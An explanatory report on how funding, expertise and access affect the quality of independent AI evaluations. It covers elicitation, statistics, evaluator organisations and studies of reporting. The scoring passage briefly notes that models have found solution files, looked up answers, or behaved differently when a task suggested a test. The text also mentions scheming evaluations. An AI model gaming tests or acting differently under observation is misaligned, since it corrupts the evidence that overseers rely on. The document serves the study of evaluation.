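# How Funding, Expertise and Access Shape the Technical Quality of Independent AI Evaluations

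## What independent AI evaluations are and what makes one technically good

An AI evaluation is a test that measures a property of an AI system under stated conditions. It might test how well the system writes software or whether it can break into a computer network. Most evaluations resemble exams. The evaluators give the system a set of tasks, record what it does, score the results and draw a conclusion. Other designs include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the system than with an alternative such as an internet search.

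Companies that build AI systems evaluate them before release, but outsiders also evaluate them, and some rules now rely on these independent evaluations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices. A company is exempt only if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe or cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry association, says developers also have reasons of their own to invite outside evaluators, who can confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement the developer's expertise.

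An evaluation is independent when people outside the developer choose the methods and report the conclusions without undue influence from the developer. Independence does not guarantee that they do the work well.

### Evaluations and audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes AI systems or the organizations operating them. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can rely on those claims or know that the organization meets a standard. Someone evaluating a model's hacking ability has it try to break into test machines. Someone auditing the company behind the model might check whether staff ran such a test before release, who approved the result, and how well the company guards the model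 against theft. An audit can use evaluations as evidence, but much of it concerns the organization's staff and records.

People use these terms loosely, though. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) distinguishes a technical audit, which measures a system's inputs and outputs for accuracy or bias, from a compliance audit, which checks whether an organization has completed required steps. A technical audit in this sense is an evaluation. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also applies "audit" to formal evaluations of models, and *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) warns that people use these terms so interchangeably that they risk losing their meaning. The confusion matters in practice because people can mistake a test of a model for supervision of the company that made it. Bogen cites METR, a nonprofit that has tested models in partnership with leading developers and has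 warned that nobody should treat this work as meaningful oversight. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) notes that few frameworks try to cover both the process of building a system and the outcomes it produces.

### Parties, and what "nongovernmental" covers

Auditors classify assessments by the assessor's relationship to the company being assessed. Groves and colleagues give the usual definitions. In a first-party assessment, a company assesses its own products. In a second-party assessment, an outsider under contract to the company does the work, and in a third-party assessment, an outsider with no contract does it.

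Second and third parties are hard to tell apart in AI. An outsider who wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's permission, and developers typically grant it through individually negotiated contracts. On a strict reading, such a contract makes the outsider a second party, even if it involves no payment. Bogen therefore treats independence as a matter of degree that depends on who decides which systems and questions can be investigated, who controls publication, and whether the evaluator hopes for more work from the same client.

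"Nongovernmental" is a cruder label because it only rules out government bodies. It covers university groups, charities and accounting firms, which normally cannot compel a company to give them access as a state might, but otherwise have little in common. A university lab may have doctoral students and a need to publish, a charity has donors, and an accounting firm has paying clients and long experience checking records. *Frontier AI Auditing* reflects this variety. Its authors include people from Stanford, Cambridge, METR, an insurance venture called the AI Underwriting Company, and UL Solutions, which tests and certifies consumer products.

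### The parts of technical quality

Technical quality is how well an evaluation's methods and evidence support its conclusions. It has six parts, and a reader can check each one if the report is detailed enough.

A test is valid to the degree that it measures what it is claimed to measure. A multiple-choice quiz on network security, for example, measures knowledge of the subject but not the ability to break into a network. Results must also hold outside the test setting, which researchers call external or ecological validity.

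Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts or further training. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the EU code requires elicitation to match what likely misusers of the model could manage and to fit the way people will ordinarily use the model.

A score is statistically precise if it would change little when evaluators repeated the test or drew different tasks of the same kind. The effect of drawing different tasks is easy to forget. AI 800-3, a report from the US standards agency NIST, addresses it by applying a regression method to 22 frontier models on three popular benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The method estimates accuracy on tasks beyond those in the test, and it quantified the uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression.

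Coverage is how fully the tasks address the risks that matter. Reproducibility means that another team with the same access could repeat the work and get consistent results. To support this, Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to record their procedures and reasoning, and to write down their questions and success criteria before they see any results. The sixth part is restraint, which means drawing conclusions no stronger than the evidence supports.

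All six draw on the same budget. The fullest practical guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), does not specify which steps to keep when resources are short. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, and summarizes its members' working practice. It does not show experimentally that evaluators who follow it reach truer conclusions. There is also no settled professional consensus. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft guide, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

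### One evaluation, from question to report

Suppose a small nonprofit wants to find out how good a new model is at hacking. The failures in this example are common, and most of them appear in the International Network's guidance. The guidance focuses on simpler question-and-answer tests, but the Network notes that many of the practices also apply to tests of agents, which are systems that use tools and act over many steps.

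The team needs to state precisely which ability it intends to measure, because "Is the model dangerous?" has no testable answer. It decides to test whether the model, working alone with standard security tools, can break into the network of a small company. This leaves out other abilities, such as fooling employees with fake emails or helping a human hacker who is stuck. A narrow question is fine if the team admits that it is narrow, but if the team then writes about "cyber risk" in general, the evaluation fails on coverage.

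**The tasks.** The team takes 60 practice break-ins from a public collection. Each contains a hidden string of text, called a "flag", and finding it proves the model got in. Public tasks cost little and let other groups compare results, but the solutions may be in the model's training data, in which case a high score reflects memory. Tasks that nearly every model solves, or that none can, do not separate strong models from weak ones. A puzzle with one planted flaw and no defenders may also be a poor stand-in for a company's network, and careful scoring cannot fix that validity problem. A human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks, would help the team judge whether a score of 25% is impressive, but it needs enough participants to be reliable.

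With black-box access, evaluators can only send a model inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's written reasoning or the raw scores it uses to pick its next word. White-box access gives them full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its internal activity as it runs.

The nonprofit has an ordinary black-box account, and the public version of the model refuses many hacking requests. If the team counts those refusals as failures, it will mistake the model's safeguards for a lack of ability. The service that hosts the model may also run a compressed copy, or one that accepts shorter inputs, which may perform worse than the original. The International Network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate any large gap.

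**Elicitation.** The team's first prompt produces poor results, so it rewrites the instructions, adds tools and gives the model more time to reason. These changes are legitimate and necessary, but if the team tests them on the same tasks it uses for the final score, it will keep whatever happens to suit those particular tasks. The International Network counts this among the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, though it notes that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. Of its 60 tasks, the nonprofit uses 3 to explore and 45 to tune, which leaves 12 for the final test.

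The model solves 3 of the 12 held-back tasks, or 25%. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 53%, so the result is compatible with a model that rarely succeeds and with one that succeeds half the time. If the team had held back 120 tasks and seen the same success rate, the interval would have run from about 18% to 33%. Running each of the 12 tasks many times would reduce the uncertainty from the model's own variability (outputs vary even on settings meant to remove randomness), but 12 tasks would still be a small sample of the world's networks.

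Evaluators also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a task on one attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.25$ and ten attempts, that chance is 94%. Both figures describe the same model correctly, but 25% is more relevant to an intruder who will be locked out after one mistake, and 94% to one who can keep trying, paying only for the computing. A team that hasn't decided which intruder it is worried about can choose which figure to emphasize after seeing the results.

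**Scoring.** A short program can check for a flag. Partial progress is harder to grade, so evaluators often use another language model, whose grades they then need to compare with human judgments on a sample. Models have sometimes found solution files left in the test environment or looked up answers online, and a program that checks only for the flag will count these runs as successful break-ins. A score can also be too low because the model misread an instruction or formatted its answer wrongly. The model may also behave differently because something in the task suggests a test, even if it never mentions this. The main remedy is for people to read the transcripts, especially those of failed and odd-looking runs, with help from automated scanners when there are too many to read.

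The nonprofit's evidence shows only that the public version of the model solved 3 of 12 practice tasks with these tools, these prompts and this much computing. That would not justify writing in its report that the model "cannot carry out cyberattacks". A real success shows that a model can do something, but a failure may only show that the evaluators did not find a way to get the model to do it. Readers can allow for this only if they know the test conditions, and often they do not. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on leading models, from both developers and outsiders, and found that information about access and resources was among the scarcest. They were judging how fully the reports described the work, not how well the evaluators had done it, but they also point out that a rigorous evaluation can mislead if it is reported selectively.

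### Quality and independence come apart

A volunteer group could take no industry money, have no contract with any developer and be free to publish whatever it likes, yet still produce a bad evaluation. If it typed 40 hacking requests into a public chatbot, received 40 refusals and announced that the model was harmless, its conclusion would be unfounded, because it hadn't tested what the model could do for a criminal who got around the refusals.

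Bogen describes a "cooperative audit" in which academic researchers examined a hiring tool made by the company pymetrics. The researchers published their contract, protocol and budget. The money went to their university as a research grant before they delivered any results, and the company could not edit or suppress findings except to protect proprietary information. A leading academic conference published the peer-reviewed paper. However, the audit covered only one assessment system and used definitions and metrics fixed in advance, so it did not cover harms outside those definitions, however skilled the auditors were. Other scholars still objected to apparent conflicts of interest, but the researchers had disclosed enough for critics to debate the arrangement. When another hiring company, HireVue, hired the auditing firm ORCAA, it required readers to accept a legal agreement before they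 could see the report, and the report did not state how far HireVue had influenced the wording of the findings.

Standards for third-party evaluation, such as AEF-1 (2025), have so far focused on the conditions of the work. Good conditions make good work possible but do not guarantee it. In the hacking example, more computing would have allowed more attempts, and more staff time would have allowed more tasks and a proper reading of the transcripts. Someone with experience of real intrusions might have rejected the puzzles from the start, and training might have taught the team to keep its tuning and test data separate. Access to a version of the model without safeguards would have removed the refusals. The source of an evaluator's money could affect any of these choices, as well as the wording of the conclusion. No known study measures all six inputs (computing, staff time, expertise, training,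 funding source and access) against the quality of evaluations across many evaluators. The evidence on each is piecemeal and comes from experiments on AI systems, descriptive surveys, and research on inspectors and auditors in older industries.

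## Who carries out nongovernmental evaluations

In 2021, independent evaluators of AI systems were best known for finding bias in software that makes decisions about people, such as which job applicants to interview. As of late 2026, the most prominent evaluators test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities and for signs that the models might act against their developers' wishes. Most of these newer organizations are small. Some rely on donations, while others sell services or have taken investment.

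### The field in 2021

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, made the first broad survey of the people doing this work. They listed 438 individuals at 189 organizations who audited algorithms or did closely related work. Their definition of "audit" was broad enough to include most technical evaluations. They interviewed ten leaders in the field, then ran an anonymous survey from September 23 to October 29, 2021, and received 152 responses.

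These 152 people are not a representative sample of the list. The researchers first sent the survey directly to people on the list, and 57 of them, about 13%, replied. The other 95 respondents used a public link shared on social media and in the newsletter of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, so the response rate for that group is unknown. Readers of that newsletter probably worry about algorithmic harm more than most, which may help explain why 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits. Ninety of the 152 were in the United States.

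Respondents could choose several roles. They included 96 researchers, 65 advocates and three regulators, but only 56 people had personally worked on an audit. Of these, 12 called themselves first-party auditors, 16 second-party and 11 third-party. That is at most 39 people, so at least 17 had audited an AI system without choosing any of the three labels. Some may have skipped the question, or the labels may have fitted their work badly.

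The paper does not count the 189 organizations by type, but it gives examples of three types. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and Google had internal teams. Consultancies such as ORCAA and Parity worked for clients, as did Deloitte's British firm. The third parties included journalists at ProPublica and the Markup, the American Civil Liberties Union, a law firm called Foxglove, and university researchers. ProPublica's best-known audit examined a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. That kind of work required records, statistics and some knowledge of the courts, but very little computing power.

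The auditors ranked companies' refusal to be audited and the cost of an audit as the two biggest barriers. Several interviewees attributed the refusals to lawyers, who reasoned that a company is safer if it doesn't know whether its software discriminates. A journalist who collected data by automated means feared prosecution under a US computer crime law, even though one court had ruled that such research was legal. No first-party (in-house) auditor reported lacking necessary data or technical access, but 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. The whole sample had only 11 third-party auditors, so that 50% is at most five people, which plausibly indicates a real problem but is too few to estimate its size well.

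The survey also could not establish how good the audits were, because it mostly recorded what auditors said about themselves. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their process, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results. Several cited confidentiality agreements with clients. Only 7% used a standardized framework and set of tools, so two auditors examining the same system might have measured different things. Every person whom more than one respondent named as "best in class" had published at least one audit.

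The survey closed 13 months before ChatGPT brought general-purpose chatbots to the public, so its percentages are not a reliable description of evaluators today.

### Nonprofits and companies that study frontier risks

METR began as the evaluation team at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, which announced in 2023 that the team would become independent. It is best known for a chart of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. In *How do you measure an AI boom?*, The Indian Express called it an "obscure 30-person nonprofit" whose chart had become an obsession among AI researchers and investors. In November 2026, METR's website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, as well as leaders and policy staff.

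METR depends on donations and also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. GiveRadar's page *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* lists annual revenue of $13.6 million, dated fiscal 2024, and Impala's page of the same name lists an operating budget of about $8.2 million, dated 2025, so the two figures may not describe the same year.

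METR has outgrown both figures. Its *November 2025 progress report* estimated that each of its three main lines of work (measuring capabilities, assessing risk and monitoring AI systems) could use about $5 million in 2026. METR later secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* That is nearly nine times the budget on Impala's page, but the article does not specify how many years the money must last. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it is short of researchers rather than money.

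Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It started in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that handles money and legal duties for a newer project. At the end of 2024, Apollo Research (2024) reported hiring five people in six months. But it still wanted recurring seven-figure commitments from donors, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a business whose legal purpose includes a public good as well as profit. Apollo Research (2026) argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet growing demand for its work. The announcement lists the investors in its first funding round but not how much they invested. Philanthropy still funds its governance work and some of its research.

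In July 2026 Apollo's team page listed 36 staff: 27 members of technical staff, four people working on governance and policy, and five who were executives or ran operations. Not all 27 technical staff were evaluators. According to the *Apollo Update May 2026*, the research team now mainly studies how scheming might arise in future models, and evaluations are its "second priority" because they cannot show what the next generation of models will do. A separate team builds and sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents.

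A single close engagement with a developer can therefore occupy a large share of such an organization's staff. Apollo Research reported in November 2026 that its pilot inside OpenAI involved six evaluators over four months. That is more than a fifth of the technical staff on the July list. Four such projects at once would need 24 people, nearly all of that staff.

Transluce, a nonprofit that launched in October 2024, mainly builds tools that other evaluators use. Its founders come from academic computer science, and its head of governance previously led the US government's AI standards center. Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, an undated appeal to donors, sets a target of $11 million for the year and puts earned revenue at about 20% of its funding, but does not give a staff count. About 60% of the money would go to expanding existing research, including a tenfold increase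 in the computing budget, and 15% to evaluating model releases and risks of urgent public concern. If Transluce raised the full $11 million and kept to those shares, it would spend about $1.65 million on those evaluations.

Transluce has more influence than one would expect from that sum. It set up the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard. More than 25 organizations, including METR, Apollo, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have used its program Docent to analyze records of what AI agents did. Shared software spares small teams from building their own, but it also makes their results less independent of one another, because several evaluators could miss the same kind of misbehavior if Docent failed to detect it.

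Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and runs benchmarks, is an example of how quickly funding has grown. Its *Funders* page lists $8.5 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. The second grant is for general support over an unstated period. Epoch also does a good deal of work besides evaluation, including a public tracker of data centers, for which Coefficient Giving gave it $2.74 million in March 2026.

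Other groups work with far less money. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, describes a $500,000 grant to a team at the nonprofit FAR.AI that is developing tests of whether models manipulate people. Another $200,000 went to Apart Research for a six-month task force on the same subject. Some organizations are more specialized. SecureBio concentrates on biological risks, and the company Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. AVERI develops proposals for how audits should operate, and *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author works there.

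All of these groups are small compared with LMArena, a company that ranks models using the preferences of ordinary users. In January 2026 LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It claimed more than 5 million monthly users. It sells evaluations to AI companies and works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, among others. Its annualized sales were over $30 million in December 2025, less than four months after it launched its first commercial product. Developers will evidently pay a lot to learn which model their customers prefer. That information helps them sell a product, whereas a finding that a model can help with a cyberattack may delay its release. LMArena is nongovernmental and outside the developers, but its evaluations mostly address different questions from METR's.

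### Testing models and judging evidence

Readers also need to know what kind of work an organization does to interpret its size. Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research divides outside assessment into generating facts and analyzing evidence. METR does both, generating facts when it measures what a model can do and analyzing evidence when it reviews a risk report that Anthropic has written about its own models. Apollo generates facts when it tests models for scheming, and the nonprofit SaferAI analyzes evidence when it rates companies on safety. METR's Frontier Risk Report combines the two kinds of work. For that report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's progress report for March to June 2026.

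Shlegeris suspects that the two jobs need different skills, and doubts that one organization gains much from doing both. For instance, the people who try to break into a company's network need not work for the group that judges the company's overall risk. He expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the relevant facts and the developer to report the rest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance, but accept that a single organization may need subcontractors or partners to cover all four.

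Both positions allow specialists to work separately, but they differ over how much is lost when the person judging the evidence did not produce it. For example, someone who received only the final score from the hacking test in the previous section could not tell how many of the failures were refusals. A good written record would solve that problem, but Staufer and colleagues found that written records are often thin. Neither Shlegeris nor Brundage and colleagues tested whether combined or separate teams reach better conclusions.

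### Universities, bias auditors and accounting firms

University groups and the nonprofits often share people and tools. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, also runs a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and designed MMLU, a widely used benchmark. Academic labs at Princeton and the University of Illinois have used Transluce's Docent. An academic group's size is hard to compare with METR's because a lab's finances are part of its university's accounts and its members may also teach, study and do unrelated research. The number of authors on an evaluation paper doesn't show how many months each of them spent on it.

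A New York City law passed in 2021 and effective in 2023 requires outside audits of automated hiring tools, which has given the bias auditors in the 2022 survey a source of paid work. Such a law weakens the barrier those auditors ranked highest, because employers who use the tools can no longer decline an audit. It still does not settle who sees the results. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that clients would not hire her if she demanded publication. Journalists and civil-society groups are freer to publish, but they usually have only the data they can collect from outside.

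*A new frontier* (Jamie Roessner, Journal of Accountancy, 2025) describes how EY, one of the world's largest accounting firms, has been adapting its existing services to AI. The closest precedent is the SOC 2 report, in which accountants examine whether a company's controls keep customers' data secure and private. An equivalent for AI might cover how the company governs development, whether the people in charge are competent, and which measurements it tracks. An executive at the accountants' professional body expects work for AI developers to focus more on whether the system functions properly, and work for businesses that use AI to focus more on governance.

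Most of this work is auditing rather than testing models, and a firm can do it well without skill at elicitation. Licensing rules require accountants to have the relevant expertise on their teams, which for AI includes understanding code, data security and the testing of deployed systems. EY's Richard Jackson describes pairing an auditor with an IT professional. These accounts come from the profession's own magazine and describe how the work should be done, and Jackson calls the area "very much an emerging" one. EY's total headcount would also be a poor measure of its capacity for this work, because almost all of its employees do something else.

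### How outsiders compare with governments and developers

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, is much larger than any of the nonprofits whose staff numbers appear above. As of January 2026, it had over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. METR and Apollo together list 52 technical staff, about half as many. At $1.30 to the pound, the institute's annual budget is around $86 million, roughly ten times the $8.2 million that Impala reports for METR. METR's new commitments narrow the gap, but they total $71 million, which is less than the institute's budget for one year.

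A large public body can employ specialists in several fields and still have staff available when a developer releases a model at short notice. A group of 30 has to choose between testing many models lightly and spending months on one developer's models. But the institute's larger staff does not prove that its evaluations are better, and its budget also pays for work other than testing.

Some nongovernmental evaluators also receive money or work from governments. METR lists the UK institute among its funders. METR and Transluce have contracts with the European AI Office, and FAR.AI is developing its manipulation tests for a consortium of that office. Founders Pledge argues that the office lacks the capacity to enforce the EU's safety standards alone and that nonprofits are helping it. If so, some governments are relying on organizations smaller than their own institutes for the technical work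 needed to enforce a law.

Outside evaluators are harder to compare with developers' own safety teams, because "safety" covers many jobs. One employee might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, another might watch for misuse by customers, and a third might test the next model before release. Only the third does the same work as an outside evaluator. A useful comparison would count the testers separately, along with the engineers who maintain their testing software, and measure the computing power they can use without asking permission.

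The same problem affects comparisons among outside evaluators. The staff pages of METR and Apollo do not show how many people worked on a given evaluation or for how long. One group of 30 might have ten people test a model for two months, while another group of the same size has two people test it for a week. Staff time and computing per evaluation are therefore the figures most directly relevant to quality, and neither can be inferred from an annual budget.

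## How evaluation quality has been measured and compared

No known study compares different kinds of evaluators on how sound their work is. Researchers have instead collected published reports and scored how much each one discloses. In most of these comparisons, outside evaluators disclose more than developers, but the headline figures overstate their lead, and a fully described test can still be unsound. The evidence also comes only from reading documents. Nobody has run an experiment in which several evaluators test the same system and a referee who knows the right answer checks their conclusions.

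### Developers' and outsiders' reports on social impact

The largest comparison is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026). It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, including technical papers, blog posts and press releases, and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of those 248, 211 came entirely from outsiders and 17 entirely from developers. The other 20 came from developers that had tested rivals' models as well as their own. The researchers counted the results for rivals' models as third-party, so the term includes competitors as well as academics.

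They scored each source on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A source got 0 on a subject if it reported no evaluation and 1 if it made only a vague remark such as "we check for bias". A concrete result with little explanation of the method, such as a bare benchmark score, got 2. A 3 required enough detail about the data, metric and design for a reader to understand the result in context. The rules differed slightly for environmental impact and financial costs, where a source could earn a 1 by naming the hardware and running time, since a reader could use these to make an estimate.

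Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research did the scoring. As a check, two of them independently scored each of 390 items. They gave the same score in 333 cases (85%) and differed by more than one point in only 15. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.75 for the release reports and 0.83 for the later sources. The scores therefore depend only a little on who did the scoring.

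First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports averaged 2.64. In the same paper, academic developers coincidentally also averaged 0.77. That average is for the release reports of eight models that universities and academic consortia built, and does not cover academics' evaluations of other people's models. The corresponding averages were 0.56 for both companies and nonprofit developers, and 0.36 for government developers.

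Outsiders might score higher simply because they study different models, or study them in different years. Reuel and colleagues used an ordinal regression to allow for this. An ordinal regression suits scores that have an order but no fixed distance between steps, since the move from 0 to 1 may not mean the same as the move from 2 to 3. For a score $y$ and any level $k$, it models

$$\log\frac{P(y>k)}{P(y\le k)}=\eta-c_k$$

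where $c_k$ is a threshold for that level and $\eta$ adds up the effects of the predictors. These were whether the report was first-party, whether the model's weights were public, what type of organization built it, and the year, with further adjustments for the developer, country and region. The first-party effect ran from −2.22 for financial costs to −4.66 for unequal performance. In terms of odds, a first-party report's odds of scoring above any given level were about one-ninth of a third-party report's on financial costs, and about one-hundredth on unequal performance.

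The paper's text reports the gap for all seven subjects, but its tables support it for only six. The seventh, labor conditions, had no third-party entries, so the data cannot show a difference, and the estimate is close to zero with a very wide interval.

### Why the gap overstates the difference

Much of the gap comes from how the two groups entered the dataset. A developer that released a model and published nothing on privacy received a zero for privacy, while an outsider who did not publish on privacy received no score, because the dataset included third-party sources only where an evaluation existed.

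The paper's tables allow a rough correction. They list 1,522 first-party entries, each a score for one model on one subject. Of the 1,302 entries that came from release reports, 873 were zeros. An average of 0.77 over 1,522 entries implies a total of about 1,170 points. If all of those points belong to the 649 remaining entries, developers averaged about 1.8 when they reported anything. The gap then falls from 1.87 points to about 0.8, so unreported subjects account for more than half of it. The zeros still matter for judging how well developers cover the risks, since a report that omits privacy tells a reader nothing about it, but they are not evidence that developers test badly when they do test.

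The remaining 0.8 points are also hard to interpret. Apart from leaderboards, the researchers accepted third-party work only if it had passed peer review, and reviewers tend to demand a description of methods, while press releases are not reviewed at all. A paper about bias can also cover bias in depth, whereas a release report has to cover everything the model does. The comparison is therefore partly between two kinds of document. A fairer comparison would have included outsiders' blog posts and unpublished reports, or limited the developers to their peer-reviewed papers.

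The third-party average also depends heavily on one subject, sensitive content, which has established tests and accounts for just over half of the 2,719 third-party entries. On financial costs, third parties averaged only 1.0 for models from Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, presumably because the developers had not released the necessary figures. The 2,719 entries also come from only 231 sources, since one paper may test a dozen models. The regression groups entries by developer, country and region but not by source, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

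The study also excluded reports that developers had produced with METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, the best-known evaluators of dangerous abilities, because the reports covered subjects such as biosecurity. The 2.64 figure is therefore not evidence that METR or Apollo does better work than a developer's own safety team.

The scale's most important limit is that it measures only detail. In their abstract, Reuel and colleagues call third-party coverage of bias and harmful content "more rigorous", but later acknowledge that they did not assess whether anyone's methods were sound. They rightly argue that nobody can judge quality without adequate disclosure, but disclosure does not make an evaluation sound. Suppose the nonprofit in the hacking example had tuned its prompts on its final test tasks and described exactly how it did so. It would deserve a 3 for detail even though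 its result would be inflated.

A low score is equally ambiguous, because a developer may test carefully and keep the results private. The researchers interviewed ten people who worked on AI models or evaluations, and several described decisions about what to publish more than a lack of skill. One company employee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies preferred to report nothing. Another said evaluations often went ahead only if they helped sell the product, affected business metrics or were required by regulation. Some developers also publish late. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 came out a year and a half after the model. The researchers found these later reports more thorough than those published at release, although they had few of them.

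### When both parties report the same test

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) makes a newer comparison that avoids the problem of missing tests. It draws on about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The paper checks whether each report gave basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answer and the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words. On average, the outsiders' reports gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers' gave 0.0%.

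Outsiders did better here on matched tests, so the choice of subject can't explain the difference. But even they left out five-sixths of the settings. Part of their lead may come from how the results reached the collection. Some arrived as logs from testing software, which records settings automatically, while others came from leaderboards and published documents. If outsiders supplied logs more often, they would score higher without having been more careful.

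In the same collection, organizations rarely checked each other's results. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. The researchers could compare the same metric across organizations in 181 cases, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold does not account for sampling error, so some of the differences may be noise.

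Some differences between published scores are clearly not noise. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8. The model and benchmark were nominally the same, and the difference came from the software that ran the test. It can be explained without assuming that either evaluator was incompetent or wanted to flatter Meta.

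### What evaluation reports leave out

Comparing evaluators fairly also requires information about their staff, computing, time and access. The 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, from 2023 to early 2025, rarely disclose it. The researchers used 25 earlier papers on evaluation and auditing to derive six kinds of context that a report should give. They scored each report on all six, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. Thirteen of the reports came from developers and seven from outsiders: three from METR, one from Apollo and three from government institutes. The table averages the published scores for each group.

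| Kind of context | What a report should cover | All 20 reports | 7 by outsiders | 13 by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| What | Scope, goal and type of evaluation | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.15 |
| How | Procedure and meaning of the scores | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, computing, time, funding | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
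| Integrity | How evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Review | Independent checks, corrections, clear summaries | 1.10 | 1.43 | 0.92 |

Twelve of the 20 reports mentioned the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background, such as their record of earlier evaluations. Only three disclosed anything about how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Those reports mostly described people hired to provide human baselines and included little about the core team. Seven reports gave some information about access or resources, but all earned only the minimal score. Four mentioned peer review or another quality check before publication.

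Outside evaluators disclosed no more about themselves than developers did. They scored lower on their own identity, and none of their seven reports earned a point for integrity, which covers the conflicts of interest that make people want outside evaluators. The sample is small, and developers' reports have an advantage because readers already know who employs the authors. Still, readers of outside reports from this period could usually learn what the evaluators had tested, but not who they were or how they had come to do the work.

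Staufer and colleagues also scored each report on whether it explained its choices, assumptions and limitations. Across all nine items, outsiders' reports averaged just under 1.0 and developers' averaged 0.8. This gap is far smaller than the one in the social-impact study. It is also much smaller than the spread among four Google DeepMind documents, which scored from 0.56 to 1.44. Readers therefore can't predict much about a report's completeness from whether a developer or an outsider wrote it.

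Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, only two required or recommended that reports describe the evaluators' access and resources, while eight called for disclosures about integrity. Interviewees also attributed gaps in reporting to a lack of time and to evaluators' belief that technical details are enough to show the quality of the work. One said that resources, including time, are hard to measure when the situation is chaotic. For instance, an evaluator who gets a new version of the model halfway through the test may not know afterwards how many hours went into each version.

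### How rigorous published benchmarks are

Another approach is to have experts judge the methods themselves. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this for language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, narrowed them down by keyword and with the help of a language model, and assigned the remaining 522 to 29 expert reviewers. The reviewers kept 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, then answered questions about what each benchmark was supposed to measure, how its authors chose the tasks and scored the answers, and what they concluded.

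Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Readers of the rest had no formal way to tell whether a model that scored 71% was better than one that scored 69%. About half (53.4%) presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was intended to measure, and 32.4% compared models with a human baseline. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability in question, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% drew their tasks entirely from easily available data.

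These figures describe the general rigor of work that had already passed peer review at selective conferences. They are a reason for caution about the social-impact study, whose third-party papers had to meet a similar condition. A peer-reviewed paper can earn a 3 for detail by describing its dataset and metric thoroughly, yet include no error bars and no argument that the test is valid.

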